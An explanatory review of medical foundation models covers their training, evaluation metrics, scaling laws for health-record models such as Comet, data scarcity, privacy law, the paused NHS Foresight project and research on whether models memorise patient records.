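# Limits of Foundation Models in Healthcare: Scarce Data, Complex Records and Clinical Validation

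## Foundation models and the data of medicine

A foundation model is a large artificial intelligence (AI) model that developers pretrain on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford University coined the term in 2021. Large language models (LLMs), which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, are foundation models that learn to predict text. Others work on X-rays, microscope slides, or the coded entries in a patient's electronic health record (EHR), the digital file of diagnoses, drugs, test results, visits and free-text notes.

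Medical AI models used to be much narrower. To detect pneumonia, developers collected chest X-rays, had experts label each one as showing pneumonia or not, and trained a model that could do nothing else. In *Foundation models for generalist medical artificial intelligence* (2023), Moor, Banerjee and colleagues noted that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved more than 500 AI models for clinical medicine, most of them for only one or two tasks. They expected a single kind of model to replace most of these. A clinician would describe a task in plain English, provide whatever images, notes and laboratory results were available, and receive an answer with its reasoning. This was still a forecast in 2023, when the LLMs that could reason about medicine could not take in images and often got facts wrong.

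In June 2026, 703,265 American physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants used OpenEvidence, a platform that answers clinical questions with an LLM, up from 355 in January 2024. These figures come from a *JAMA* study summarised in Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. Treatment and management were the main topics of questions about clinical decisions, and only 13.9% of all queries were about diagnosis. Clinicians often asked about fields other than their own. The share of such questions ranged from 35% in one specialty to 88% in emergency medicine, according to Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026), a blog essay on the study. Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence, and the study measured use, not whether the answers were right or care improved. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician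 Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 1,692 physicians, reports a larger share, over 80%, using AI at work. However, that figure covers any kind of AI, and the detailed findings describe it as "awareness or use", a looser measure than use alone.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning, prompting and retrieval

Pretraining comes first and costs the most. Developers take a large body of unlabelled data, hide part of it, such as the next word of a sentence or a patch of an image, and train the model to predict the hidden part. With text, the model assigns a probability *p* to every token (a unit of text, such as a piece of a word) that could come next. Training then adjusts the model's weights, which are its internal numbers, to minimise −log *p* for the token that actually followed. For example, a model will better predict the next word of "potassium was high, so we stopped the" if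 its weights hold some information about which drugs raise potassium.

No expert has to label the training data, because the data already contain the answers. This matters a great deal in medicine, where labels are expensive. Early deep-learning models for skin cancer and diabetic eye disease needed almost 130,000 images that clinicians had labelled by hand, according to Stanford HAI's *How Foundation Models Can Advance AI in Healthcare* (2022). But training without labels takes a large volume of data. OpenAI used 45 terabytes of text for GPT-3, its 2020 LLM.

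Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further on a smaller, more specific dataset, adjusting weights that are already a good starting point. *The Shaky Foundations of Clinical Foundation Models* (Wornow, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that trains on Wikipedia and then on 100 labelled tweets, and so outperforms a model trained only on the tweets. Medical developers do the same with labelled scans or notes. Stanford HAI wrote in 2022 that some of them reported needing a tenth of the usual labelled data.

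In prompting, the user gives the model an instruction, perhaps with a few worked examples, and the model responds without any change to its weights. Moor and colleagues imagined a doctor giving a model the histories of ten patients with a newly emerged infection, Langya henipavirus, and asking how likely it was that the next patient had it too.

In retrieval, software searches a database for documents relevant to the user's question and puts them into the model's input along with the question. OpenEvidence does this with a curated set of medical sources and cites them in its answers, according to the systematic review *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*.

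A hospital can adapt a foundation model through fine-tuning, prompting or retrieval, and many products combine all three. Fine-tuning produces a new model, which the hospital ought to test as such. Prompting takes minutes and needs no training data, but a small change of wording can change the answer. Retrieval can supply a guideline published after pretraining ended, although the model may still misread it.

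### Four kinds of model

General LLMs, such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, learn from web-scale text. Medical writing is a small part of that text, but it was enough for such models to reach passing scores on US medical licensing questions by early 2023. Other developers have trained LLMs mainly on medical papers and hospital notes.

EHR event models usually take as input a chronological sequence of coded events from a patient's history, such as diagnoses, prescriptions and admissions, rather than sentences. Each event is a token. Older models typically output a vector, a long list of numbers that summarizes the history. A hospital can feed this vector into a small second model that predicts, for instance, whether the patient will return within 30 days. Newer models predict the next event, much as an LLM predicts the next word. They include the Comet models, which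 Epic, a large vendor of record software, trained on data from more than 100 million patients.

Image encoders turn a scan or slide into a vector, as the older event models do with records, and a smaller model then uses the vector to make a diagnosis. UNI does this for microscope slides. *Foundation Models in Biomedical Imaging*, a survey by Muneer, Zhang and colleagues (2025), reports that RAD-DINO, a radiology encoder trained on images without any text, equalled or beat the best earlier models on several kinds of task.

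Models that take both images and text learn from pairs, such as a scan and its report or a figure from a paper and its caption. BiomedCLIP's developers used fifteen million such pairs, and CONCH is a model of this type for microscope slides. In the most common method, contrastive learning, the model turns the image into one vector and the text into another, and training moves the vectors of matching pairs closer together and those of mismatched pairs further apart. A user can then classify an X-ray with no further training by checking whether its vector is closer to that of "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". CheXzero, an early model of this type, matched radiologists on five findings in chest X-rays although its developers had given it no labelled images. However, Muneer and colleagues found that models trained with full expert labels for the exact task were still best at tracing the outline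 of an organ or tumour. The four kinds of model are also becoming less distinct, since the leading general LLMs now accept images as well.

### Who makes the data, and why

Hospital staff rarely record data to train models, and their reasons for recording it affect what data is available for training.

A coded diagnosis is a label from a standard list. In the American version of the International Classification of Diseases, E11.9 stands for type 2 diabetes without complications. The clinician picks the code, or a professional coder does after reading the notes. In the United States, the codes are used mainly to justify bills. Wornow and colleagues warn that these codes contain errors and inconsistencies and often give an incomplete picture of the patient. Insurance claims, which consist largely of these codes, cover far more people in less detail.

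Laboratory values are measured by machine and are usually dependable, but a missing value is harder to interpret because clinicians order tests according to what they think a patient needs. A doctor who does not suspect a heart attack will not order a troponin test, which detects damage to heart muscle, so a missing troponin value partly reflects what the doctor thought.

Doctors and nurses write notes to tell colleagues what happened and what to do next. The notes also support billing and, in a lawsuit, are evidence of what the staff did. They are full of abbreviations, half-sentences and passages copied from the previous day's notes. Training a model only on journal articles does not expose it to this kind of writing.

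A radiographer takes the X-ray, CT or MRI, and a radiologist reads it and writes a report for the doctor who requested it. Developers often take their labels from that report because it is expensive to have experts look at every image again. Muneer and colleagues treat such labels as a warning sign when nobody has checked their quality.

Microscope slides are made from tissue removed in a biopsy or an operation. Laboratory staff slice the tissue thinly and stain it, and a pathologist examines it to decide, for example, whether it is cancerous. A model needs a digital scan of the slide, but many laboratories have had no clinical reason to make one because pathologists can work from the glass slide.

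### Measuring whether a model works

Suppose a model screens 1,000 hospital patients for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and 50 of them have it. The model flags 40 of those 50, along with 95 of the 950 patients without sepsis.

Sensitivity is the share of sick patients a test flags, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of healthy patients it leaves unflagged: 855 out of 950, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who really have the condition. The model raised 135 flags and 40 were right, which makes about 30%. This last measure depends heavily on how common the condition is:

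PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

If the same model is used on a ward where 5 patients in 1,000 have sepsis, its sensitivity and specificity can stay the same while its positive predictive value drops to about 4%. Nurses would then answer about 25 false alarms for every real one.

Most models produce a score, and someone has to choose the level at which it triggers an alarm. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures performance without fixing that level. It is the chance that the model scores a random sick patient above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A sepsis model with an AUROC of 0.85 would give the patient with sepsis the higher score in about 85 of 100 such pairs.

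A model can rank patients well by risk and still give them inaccurate risks. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match how often the event happens. Among 100 patients given a 20% risk of sepsis, about 20 should develop it. Halving every predicted risk would leave the model's AUROC unchanged but ruin its calibration, and a doctor who treats everyone above a 15% risk would then miss many patients.

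Wornow and colleagues also criticize AUROC and similar scores for ignoring limits on how many patients staff can act on. They recommend scoring a model by how many of its few highest-ranked patients really need help, because a nursing team may have time for only a handful of alerts a day.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. A new X-ray scanner causes it because the images look different even though the patients are the same. Moor and colleagues hoped that staff could deal with this by prompting the model with a few images from the new machine. Distribution shift also affects patient records. According to Stanford HAI, laboratory results mean much the same everywhere, but patterns of care differ between hospitals, and sepsis models use both. After heavy criticism of its sepsis model's performance, Epic began retraining the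 model on each hospital's data before switching it on.

The usual check is external validation, which means testing a finished model on data from an institution that supplied none of its training data. For example, a team that trained a model on patients in Boston might test it unchanged on records from Chicago. Muneer and colleagues report that image classifiers often do significantly worse on outside data, and they count a paper that reports only one internal test as an example of hype.

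### Three obstacles

By the spring of 2023, researchers had pointed out that good clinical data are scarce and hard to share, that records and images vary between hospitals, and that a high test score does not show that patients benefit. Moor and colleagues were optimistic about foundation models in medicine, but attributed their slow arrival to the difficulty of getting large, diverse datasets, the complexity of the field, and the newness of the technology. They also noted that a model that accepts any task is unusually hard to validate, because users will ask it to do things nobody has tested.

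Wornow and colleagues reviewed 84 clinical foundation models published before March 2023, 50 of them for text and 34 for patient records. Nearly all the text models were trained on just two sources: PubMed, the public index of biomedical papers, and MIMIC-III, a set of about 2 million notes from the intensive care units of one Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. Because these notes predate Covid-19, a model trained on no later hospital notes has no clinical data on patients with the disease. Many of the record models also used MIMIC-III, which covers fewer than 40,000 patients, and most others used private records from a single health system.

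Most health record models depended on structured codes. Because health systems differ in software and coding practices, a model trained in one could not easily be used in another. Few teams had released their weights, so anyone who wanted to check a result usually had to retrain the model from scratch on local data.

The review is now dated. It stops just before the release of GPT-4, and it leaves out general LLMs on the grounds that they tended to do worse than specialised ones on medical tasks. General models without special medical training are now used for a great deal of medical work, and the two datasets matter much less than they did.

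Muneer and colleagues restated the data problem in December 2025, contrasting the web-scale, often uncurated material used to train general models with medical datasets that are small, unrepresentative and restricted by privacy rules. The contrast is strongest for slides, 3D scans and coded records, which are scarce or absent on the open web. It is weaker for text, because much medical knowledge is already in print.

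The criticism of how models are tested has held up best. Roughly half of the text models in the 2023 review had not been evaluated on real clinical text, and the rest were tested mostly on language tasks such as picking out drug names. Wornow and colleagues contrasted a typical claim, high precision on 2,000 discharge notes from MIMIC-III, with a decision a hospital might face, whether to use a model across a whole health system to find patients at risk of suicide. A score on the notes cannot settle that decision, which requires a study of what happens to patients. Randomised trials of this kind, such as one in Kenya, have only recently begun to appear.

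## How much medical data exists and how much a model needs

Hospitals record far more data than any developer can train on, because privacy rules keep most records inside the institutions that made them. The largest collection yet used for an EHR event model is Cosmos, in which Epic pools de-identified records from health systems that use its software. In August 2025, Cosmos covered more than 300 million patients and 16.3 billion encounters (visits, hospital stays and other contacts with care). A year later it covered over 320 million patients and 23 billion encounters, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026). Most research teams have much less data. MIMIC-IV, the public successor to the Boston database used for many early models, has usable histories for 267,773 patients.

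### Scaling laws

The usual way to estimate how much data a model needs is a scaling law, a formula fitted to many training runs that relates a model's error to its size and the amount of training data. Size, *N*, is the number of parameters, or weights. The amount of data, *D*, is the number of tokens processed during training, counting repeats. The computing work, *C*, is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*, so on a fixed computing budget, doubling the model's size means halving the number of tokens.

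The error, or loss, is the average of the −log *p* that training minimises. For text it follows this formula closely:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

*E* is the error that no amount of training removes. The second term, A/Nᵃ, shrinks as the model grows, and the third, B/Dᵇ, shrinks as the data grow. A very small model cannot make full use of its tokens and a very large one gets too few, so the best size for a given compute budget lies in between, where aA/Nᵃ = bB/Dᵇ. In text the two exponents are nearly equal, at about 0.35, so the condition becomes D/N = (B/A)^(1/0.35). With *B* at about 2.85 times *A*, the best ratio is 20 tokens per parameter at any budget, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives.

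The figure of 20 tokens per parameter comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 LLMs and concluded that the large models of the time had been trained on too little data for their size. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained with the same compute on a quarter of the data.

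Researchers use the same procedure on medical records. They fix a compute budget, train models of several sizes within it, and plot the losses, which form a U with the best size at the bottom. Repeating this at several budgets gives two power laws:

N_best ∝ C^α and D_best ∝ C^β

The exponents must add up to about 1, because *N* × *D* is proportional to *C*. If the exponents are equal, model size and the amount of training data should grow in proportion.

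*Exploring Scaling Laws for EHR Foundation Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) was the first study of scaling laws for health-record models, and it used MIMIC-IV. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) repeated the analysis on Cosmos with ten model sizes and four budgets. *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2026) combined records from 3 million patients in Taiwan and 2 million in the United States.

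| Study | Data | α (model size) | β (tokens) | Effect of ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Text | 0.49 | 0.51 | Model 3.1 times larger, 3.2 times the tokens |
| Zhang and colleagues | 267,773 patients | 0.58 | 0.44 | Model 3.8 times larger, 2.8 times the tokens |
| Waxler and colleagues | 118 million patients | 0.520 | 0.512 | Model 3.3 times larger, 3.3 times the tokens |
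| Sun and colleagues | 5.8 million patients | 0.34 | 0.69 | Model 2.2 times larger, 4.9 times the tokens |

The Cosmos exponents are close to those for text, and they deserve the most weight because they come from by far the most data. But the three medical studies disagree. If the exponents from Taiwan and the United States are right, data would have to grow much faster than the model, which would make the shortage worse. The studies also encode records differently. Comet has a vocabulary of 7,105 tokens, and the model from Sun and colleagues has 225,568.

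### The Comet study

Waxler and colleagues, most of whom work for Epic, kept only adults with at least two face-to-face encounters within two years. That left 118 million patients, 115 billion medical events and 151 billion tokens. The data included diagnoses, laboratory results, drug orders, procedures and the time between them, but no notes or images. They held back a tenth of the patients for testing, so the training set had 136 billion tokens. They used their scaling law to choose three model sizes of 62 million, 119 million and 1 billion parameters.

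Comet predicts by simulating a patient's possible future from their history, one event at a time. Software repeats the simulation, usually 20 to 80 times, and counts the results. If 12 of 60 simulated futures include a stroke, the predicted risk is 20%.

The study covered 78 tasks. Comet had no training for any particular task, while the team trained separate supervised models, mostly regressions and decision trees, for each task on as many as 5 million labelled patient histories each. The table gives the AUROC of the largest Comet model and the best supervised model on six of the tasks.

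| Task | Comet, 1 billion parameters | Best supervised model |
|---|---|---|
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.770 | 0.718 |
| Sickle cell crisis within two years, in patients with the disease | 0.913 | 0.886 |
| Worsening of early kidney disease within a year, in type 2 diabetes | 0.762 | 0.710 |
| Heart attack within a year, in patients treated for high cholesterol | 0.809 | 0.855 |
| First heart attack within two years, general population | 0.801 | 0.852 |
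| First dementia diagnosis within two years, age 60 and over | 0.921 | 0.933 |

Comet performed best on 10 of 14 tasks for patients with type 2 diabetes and on 4 of 5 tasks involving flare-ups of a chronic illness. Its estimates of the length of a hospital stay were off by an average of 2.85 days, compared with 3.34 for the best competing model. Larger Comet models did better than smaller ones on nearly all tasks.

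Comet did worse than the supervised models on all eight outcomes for patients treated for high cholesterol. Waxler and colleagues could not explain why, but they found that Comet also forecast cholesterol values less accurately. Comet sorts each laboratory result into one of ten bands, which obscures small differences between results.

For new disease in the general population, Comet had the better AUPRC on all six tasks but the better AUROC on only one. AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, summarises positive predictive value across all levels of sensitivity and depends mainly on the highest-ranked patients. The simulations probably explain much of this difference. A patient with a 1% risk has about a 55% chance of showing the disease in none of 60 simulated futures. Many patients therefore tie at zero, which lowers AUROC but has little effect on the ranking of the patients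 at the top. Waxler and colleagues suspected a similar cause, and found that these tasks gained the most from extra simulations.

Comet's largest leads over rival models probably overstate its advantage. In tests that involved telling apart patients with similar liver, pancreatic or joint diseases, Comet reached an AUROC of 0.818 for pancreatic cancer, while its rival reached 0.481, no better than guessing. But the researchers had trained the rivals on a much broader mix of patients than the ones in the test. They also acknowledge that Comet may have picked up signs that a doctor already suspected the disease, such as the tests ordered.

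All the test patients came from the same health systems and years as the training patients, so the study has no external validation. Twenty healthcare organisations are now working to validate the model. Epic now calls it Curiosity and plans to build it into its record software in March 2027.

### A thousand tokens per parameter

Waxler and colleagues put the best ratio for medical events at about 1,000 tokens per parameter, fifty times the classic figure for text. The models they trained used between 1,345 and 1,700. The best ratio is probably this high because medical records are repetitive. A patient with diabetes has the same diagnosis, drugs and tests recorded at visit after visit, so each further token adds little information.

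Even Cosmos is small at these ratios. The largest Comet model needed 1.7 trillion tokens, so it was trained on the same 136 billion tokens about 12 times over. In a single pass, that training set would be enough for a model of roughly 136 million parameters. A medical event model the size of Chinchilla would need 70 trillion tokens. At an average of 1,278 tokens per patient, that would take records from about 55 billion people, more than six times the world's population.

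OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish token counts for their current LLMs, so the comparison here is with Llama 3 8B, a small open model that Meta released in 2024. Meta trained it on about 1,900 tokens per parameter, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). That is some 15 trillion tokens, about 110 times as many as in Comet's training set. Comet has a similar ratio of tokens to parameters, but for a different reason. Developers deliberately overtrain small text models because a small model costs less to run for millions of users. For Comet, a ratio of about this size gave the lowest loss for the compute spent.

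Training on the same records repeatedly helps only up to a point. Gao, Rajamohan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Recurrence-aware Foundation Models for Clinical Records via Next-Visit Prediction*, trained more than 80 models on records from NYU Langone Health in New York, stopping each one when it no longer improved on held-out patients. The training set had about 900,000 patients, and most runs passed over it 10 to 20 times. Models above a certain size began to fit quirks of the training patients and did worse on others. The best size was about 47 million parameters with half the patients or fewer, and 144 million with all of them.

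Gao and colleagues concluded that a hospital would gain more from more training patients than from a larger model, but the gain they measured was modest. Training on all the patients instead of a tenth of them raised the average AUROC for predicting seven diseases five years ahead from 0.723 to 0.752.

Zhang and colleagues saw little improvement beyond 28 million parameters in models trained on MIMIC-IV. By their scaling law, larger models would need more than 10 billion tokens, but the database has only 267 million for training.

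Some tasks need smaller models than others. In *A Nationwide Japanese Medical Claims Foundation Model*, Aratake, Tosaki and colleagues (2026) trained five models on insurance and hospital data from 2.3 million patients. The best models for predicting new diagnoses of high blood pressure or chronic kidney disease had 32 million or 101 million parameters, but 11 million were enough to predict whether a patient would start one of two common drugs. Aratake and colleagues attribute this to prescribing guidelines, which make prescribing more regular than the onset of disease.

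Records from another country can also supplement a small collection. Sun and colleagues trained models on different mixtures of American and Taiwanese records, each totaling 6 billion tokens, and tested them on American patients. A model trained on 100 million American tokens repeated 60 times had an average AUROC of 0.910. Replacing half of those repeats with 3 billion new Taiwanese tokens raised it to 0.912, and average AUPRC rose from 0.325 to 0.334. This supports combining data from different countries, as they argue, but the gain is small. A model trained on 6 billion Taiwanese tokens alone had an average AUROC of 0.898, lower than the model trained only on repeated American tokens, even though it had 60 times as much distinct data.

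### Rare diseases

A disease that affects 1 in 100,000 people would account for about 1,180 of Comet's 118 million patients, but only 3 patients in a research database of 300,000, about the size of MIMIC-IV. Some cases must also be kept for testing. Comet's split would leave about 1,060 for training and 118 for testing, while three cases are too few to split usefully. These figures are rough because specialist hospitals attract unusual cases and many records cover too few years to be useful.

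Developers often discard rare diseases before training starts. To keep training stable, Aratake and colleagues dropped every diagnosis and drug code that appeared fewer than 10,000 times, which left 936 diagnoses. Their sample would include about 23 people with a disease that affects 1 in 100,000, so the code for that disease would be kept only if it appeared, on average, more than 400 times in each of those people's records.

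Test results are also unreliable when there are few positive cases. Gao and colleagues tested their New York model on EHRSHOT, a public set of Stanford records with only 21 positive test cases of coeliac disease. The AUROC was 0.672, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.523 to 0.777, so the model could be anywhere from barely better than chance to fairly good.

Rarity also lowers positive predictive value, as in the sepsis example. Pancreatic cancer followed within five years in about 0.15% of the New York records. Among the 1% of records that the model ranked as highest risk, the share was 0.86%, several times the average but still only about one correct flag in 116. General LLMs can also learn about rare diseases from textbooks and case reports, where one good description may be as informative as many patient records.

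### Expert labels

Fine-tuning and testing need labels, and experts' time is expensive. The early skin cancer and eye disease models each used almost 130,000 hand-labelled images. At one minute per image, labelling that many would take a specialist over 2,100 hours, or about a year of work. Having three specialists read each image would triple the cost.

Developers pay several experts to label the same case because experts disagree. *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (Elmore et al., 2015) compared the diagnoses of 115 American pathologists with those of an expert panel. The diagnoses matched in 75% of readings overall, but in only 48% of those where the panel had found atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer). A model trained on one pathologist's labels would learn that pathologist's habits as well as the signs of disease.

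Software can extract labels from existing radiology reports at almost no cost. The US National Institutes of Health did this for 112,120 chest X-rays that it released in 2017, and expected the labels to be more than 90% accurate. Even with accuracy that high, many of the positive labels for an uncommon finding can be wrong. Suppose 200 of 10,000 X-rays show a collapsed lung, and the software correctly labels 98% of the X-rays that show one and 98% of those that don't. It finds 196 of the 200 but also wrongly labels 196 of the other 9,800 as positive, so half of its positive labels are false.

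Labels taken from diagnosis codes have similar faults, because a code may record only that a doctor was checking for a disease. For their comparison of liver, pancreatic and joint diseases, Waxler and colleagues therefore required the code to appear at two separate encounters. This removes some false cases, but it also excludes patients who have the disease but received the code once and then went elsewhere for care.

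Recent experiments support the claim that pretraining reduces the need for labelled data. Aratake and colleagues fine-tuned their pretrained models on just 100, 500 or 1,000 labelled patients and compared them with identical models trained on the same numbers of patients without pretraining. The pretrained models generally had higher AUPRC, though not for every combination of task, model size and number of labels.

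Gao and colleagues went further and used no local labels. Their model, trained only on New York data, predicted which Stanford patients would receive a first diagnosis of each of six conditions in the year after leaving hospital. It could use just 25% of the Stanford data rows because the two hospitals code differently. The team compared it with four models trained on varying numbers of labelled Stanford patients.

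For high blood pressure and lupus, the New York model beat all four rivals even when the rivals had 128 labelled patients with the condition and 128 without. For pancreatic cancer, it beat them when they had up to 32 of each. When the rivals had every available label, the best of them beat the New York model on all six conditions, narrowly for high blood pressure (0.718 against 0.705) and clearly for pancreatic cancer (0.885 against 0.786). The comparison somewhat favours the New York model, because the team tried three versions and reported the best one for each condition.

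The model's raw scores ranked patients well but were unreliable as probabilities. Gao and colleagues corrected this with a simple adjustment, which cut the average calibration error for two-year predictions from 0.0132 to 0.00085. The adjustment required patients whose outcomes were known. A hospital that adopts a pretrained model can therefore skip much of the labelling for training, but it still needs reliable labels for its own patients to calibrate the model and check whether it works.

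## Why medical records are hard to pool

A hospital that wants to train a model on more patients' records usually has to get them from other hospitals. Privacy law limits what those hospitals may share, and removing names does not make a record anonymous. The data are also worth money, which can make hospitals reluctant to share them. Even shared records are hard to combine because each hospital's software records care differently.

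### Privacy law and de-identification

In the United States, the Privacy Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) has applied to most hospitals and insurers since April 2003. A hospital may use records for treatment, billing and its own operations without asking the patient. For research, sections 164.508 and 164.512 generally require the patient's written authorisation or a review board's waiver. Few teams could ask millions of past patients, so most use de-identified records, which fall outside the rule.

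Under Section 164.514, hospitals can de-identify a record in two ways. An expert can determine that the risk of identifying the patient is very small, or the hospital can remove 18 kinds of identifier. These include names, record numbers, most geographic detail below state level, and all dates more precise than a year.

Hiding the real dates in medical records takes useful information away from researchers. MIMIC protects its patients by shifting each person's dates by a random amount. Burkhart, Solo and colleagues (2026), in *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records*, tested their models on the most recent patients from two Chicago health systems. They could not do this with MIMIC because nobody outside the hospital knows which of its patients are the most recent.

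De-identified records can still point to one person. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000 that 87% of Americans had a unique combination of five-digit ZIP code, sex and date of birth. De-identifying a record with HIPAA's list of identifiers shortens the ZIP code and birth date but leaves the medical history, and someone who already knows the patient may be able to identify them from a few unusual events. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation takes more account of this risk, treating a record without a name as personal data for anyone who could reasonably trace it back to the patient.

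The European Union has also passed a law to make health data easier to use. Regulation (EU) 2025/327, which creates the European Health Data Space, came into force on 26 March 2025 and generally applies from 26 March 2027. From 26 March 2029, hospitals and other holders must make records available for approved purposes, including training AI systems. The same requirement will cover genomic and clinical trial data from 26 March 2031. A national body will decide on each request, and researchers will work on a secure platform from which they may download only non-personal data. Patients may opt out.

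### Commercial control and incompatible systems

HIPAA allows American hospitals to sell de-identified records, and several companies have built businesses on them. Truveta, owned by a group of American health systems, sells access to their pooled data. Epic opens its Cosmos database to researchers at the health systems that contribute to it. A team outside such a network has to buy access, find a partner inside, or use public data. The European regulation weakens data holders' control over access by requiring them to share data even when trade secrets are involved, with safeguards.

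Records from two hospitals may also be hard to combine even after both agree to share them, as Gao and colleagues found when they took their New York model to Stanford. Burkhart and colleagues avoided this problem because experts had already mapped each hospital's codes for laboratory tests, vital signs and drugs onto a shared list for intensive care. Their paper notes that software can attempt this mapping but can do much worse than experts. The European regulation will require record systems to support a common exchange format, from 2029 for patient summaries and prescriptions and from 2031 for images, test results and discharge reports.

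### The Foresight model in England

England has fewer of these problems than most countries because NHS England, which runs the country's National Health Service (NHS), already holds linked records for nearly the whole population. Researchers at University College London and King's College London used these records to train an EHR event model called Foresight. *Foresight* (2022) describes their earlier version, built from the free-text records of two London hospital trusts and from MIMIC-III. For the national version, they had de-identified records of about 57 million people, containing over 10 billion events from November 2018 to December 2023, according to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*.

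The team worked in NHS England's Secure Data Environment, where approved researchers analyse records without taking copies away. Amazon Web Services and Databricks provided computing power but had no access to the data or the model. NIHR Maudsley BRC (2025), a research centre that had helped to develop the earlier version, announced the project in May 2025 and stressed that the model and data stayed under NHS control. The lead researcher, Chris Tomlinson, told Medical Device Network that a model meant for all patients must be trained on data covering all conditions, and that research often excludes minority groups and rare diseases.

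Some of the records came from general practitioners (GPs), who had supplied them for Covid-19 research. As data controllers, GPs are legally responsible for how others use their patients' records. Their trade union, the British Medical Association, and their professional body, the Royal College of General Practitioners, had not known that anyone was training an AI model on this data. The two bodies' joint IT committee wrote to NHS England to question whether the project was lawful, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Major AI project paused over patient data concerns*.

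In Pulse's *NHS England pauses 'ground-breaking' AI project following GP data concerns*, David Wrigley of the BMA said he was unclear whether NHS England had followed the correct processes. Kamila Hawthorne, chair of the RCGP, warned that any benefits of AI would suffer if patients could not trust the NHS with their data (RCGP, 2025). The committee asked NHS England to stop processing the data and to refer itself to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. NHS England paused the project in early June 2025 while its data protection officer reviewed it.

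Both bodies complained about permission, and neither alleged a leak. Researchers have trained other models on British GP records. *SurvivEHR*, by Gadd, Gokhale and colleagues, used 7.6 billion coded events from 23 million primary-care patients, about 40% as many people as Foresight used.

Foresight's builders answered that the model was Covid research. One of them noted in the slides *UK AI 2025* (2025) that the data were available only for research related to Covid-19, and that the model and its predictions stayed on the secure platform. NHS England's case study, last edited in July 2025, describes the aim as predicting health outcomes after the pandemic and refers to rigorous approval and public involvement. But it also lists uses beyond Covid-19 research among the team's future plans.

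The privacy campaign group medConfidential rejects this defence. In its complaint, the group objected that the public register of data uses had only one line on the subject, from 2020, which did not describe Foresight (medConfidential, 2025). *The Adolescent Health Study*, the group's hostile account of the people involved, alleges that the emphasis on Covid-19 appeared only after the scandal broke.

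The ICO's finding does not seem to be public. *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025), an entry in the ICO's log of information requests, shows that it withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England about Foresight. According to medConfidential, the complaint failed over who was responsible. Health Data Research UK, whose data science centre arranged the researchers' access, told the ICO that NHS England had made all the decisions. The ICO accepted this and treated NHS England as the data controller.

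In a preprint published in August 2026 and quoted by medConfidential, the model's developers report that before the pause they had trained several versions, including one on the full dataset, and had run a first evaluation on Covid-19 outcomes. They had not yet asked to take even summary results off the platform, so there is still no published measurement of the predictive performance of the largest such model in Britain.

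Foresight remains paused, and medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) reports that nobody has submitted it for approval. According to MediFormatica, the government was planning in November 2025 to issue a formal direction opening the pandemic data to other research, despite objections from doctors' representatives. The direction took effect in 2026. Its title, "GP Data for Consented Research", suggests that it covers studies whose participants have agreed to take part, but nobody asked Foresight's 57 million patients individually for their consent.

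### What a model can reveal about its training patients

The Foresight model stayed on the secure platform with the data because a trained model can itself contain patient information. When thousands of patients receive metformin after a diagnosis of type 2 diabetes, the model learns a medical pattern. But it may also lower its error by storing a sequence of events that only one patient had, which researchers call memorisation.

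Attackers can exploit a model's memorization of its training data in two main ways. In membership inference, someone who already has part of a person's record checks whether the model gives that text an unusually high probability, which suggests that the record was in the training data. Revealing this can harm the person if the data came from, say, a psychiatric hospital. In extraction, the attacker enters known facts so that the model will continue with private ones. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues showed in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021) that GPT-2 could reproduce names, phone numbers and email addresses from its training text.

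Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, looked for both kinds of leak in EHRMamba2, an EHR event model. They chose it partly because it was trained on MIMIC-IV, so they could compare its output with the training records. They prompted it with a patient's age, or with the first 10, 20 or 50 codes of the record, after removing any code directly related to a sensitive condition. They had the model generate many continuations and flagged the patient if the condition appeared in more than 30% of them.

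| Sensitive condition | Patients who have it | AUROC, age only | AUROC, 50 codes | Patients flagged, 50 codes | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | 4.7% | 0.548 | 0.742 | 23 | 41% |
| Substance abuse | 6.7% | 0.622 | 0.751 | 162 | 58% |
| Mental health condition | 6.0% | 0.604 | 0.724 | 202 | 72% |

When given only a patient's age, the model flagged nobody. With 50 codes it did much better, but so would any good predictor, which is the main difficulty in measuring memorisation. For one patient, the model predicted HIV after a very low count of CD8 immune cells, which Tonekaboni and colleagues consider sound medical inference. They were more worried about a 48-year-old with a history of falls, for whom the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of continuations. Even that prediction could reflect a general pattern, since heavy drinkers fall more often.

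The researchers changed only the patient's age in the prompt to test whether the model had memorised one person or learned a general pattern. A model that had memorised one person should become less confident when a personal detail is wrong. In the two cases they describe, hepatitis C and alcohol abuse, the predictions stayed similar at nearby ages, which suggests a general pattern.

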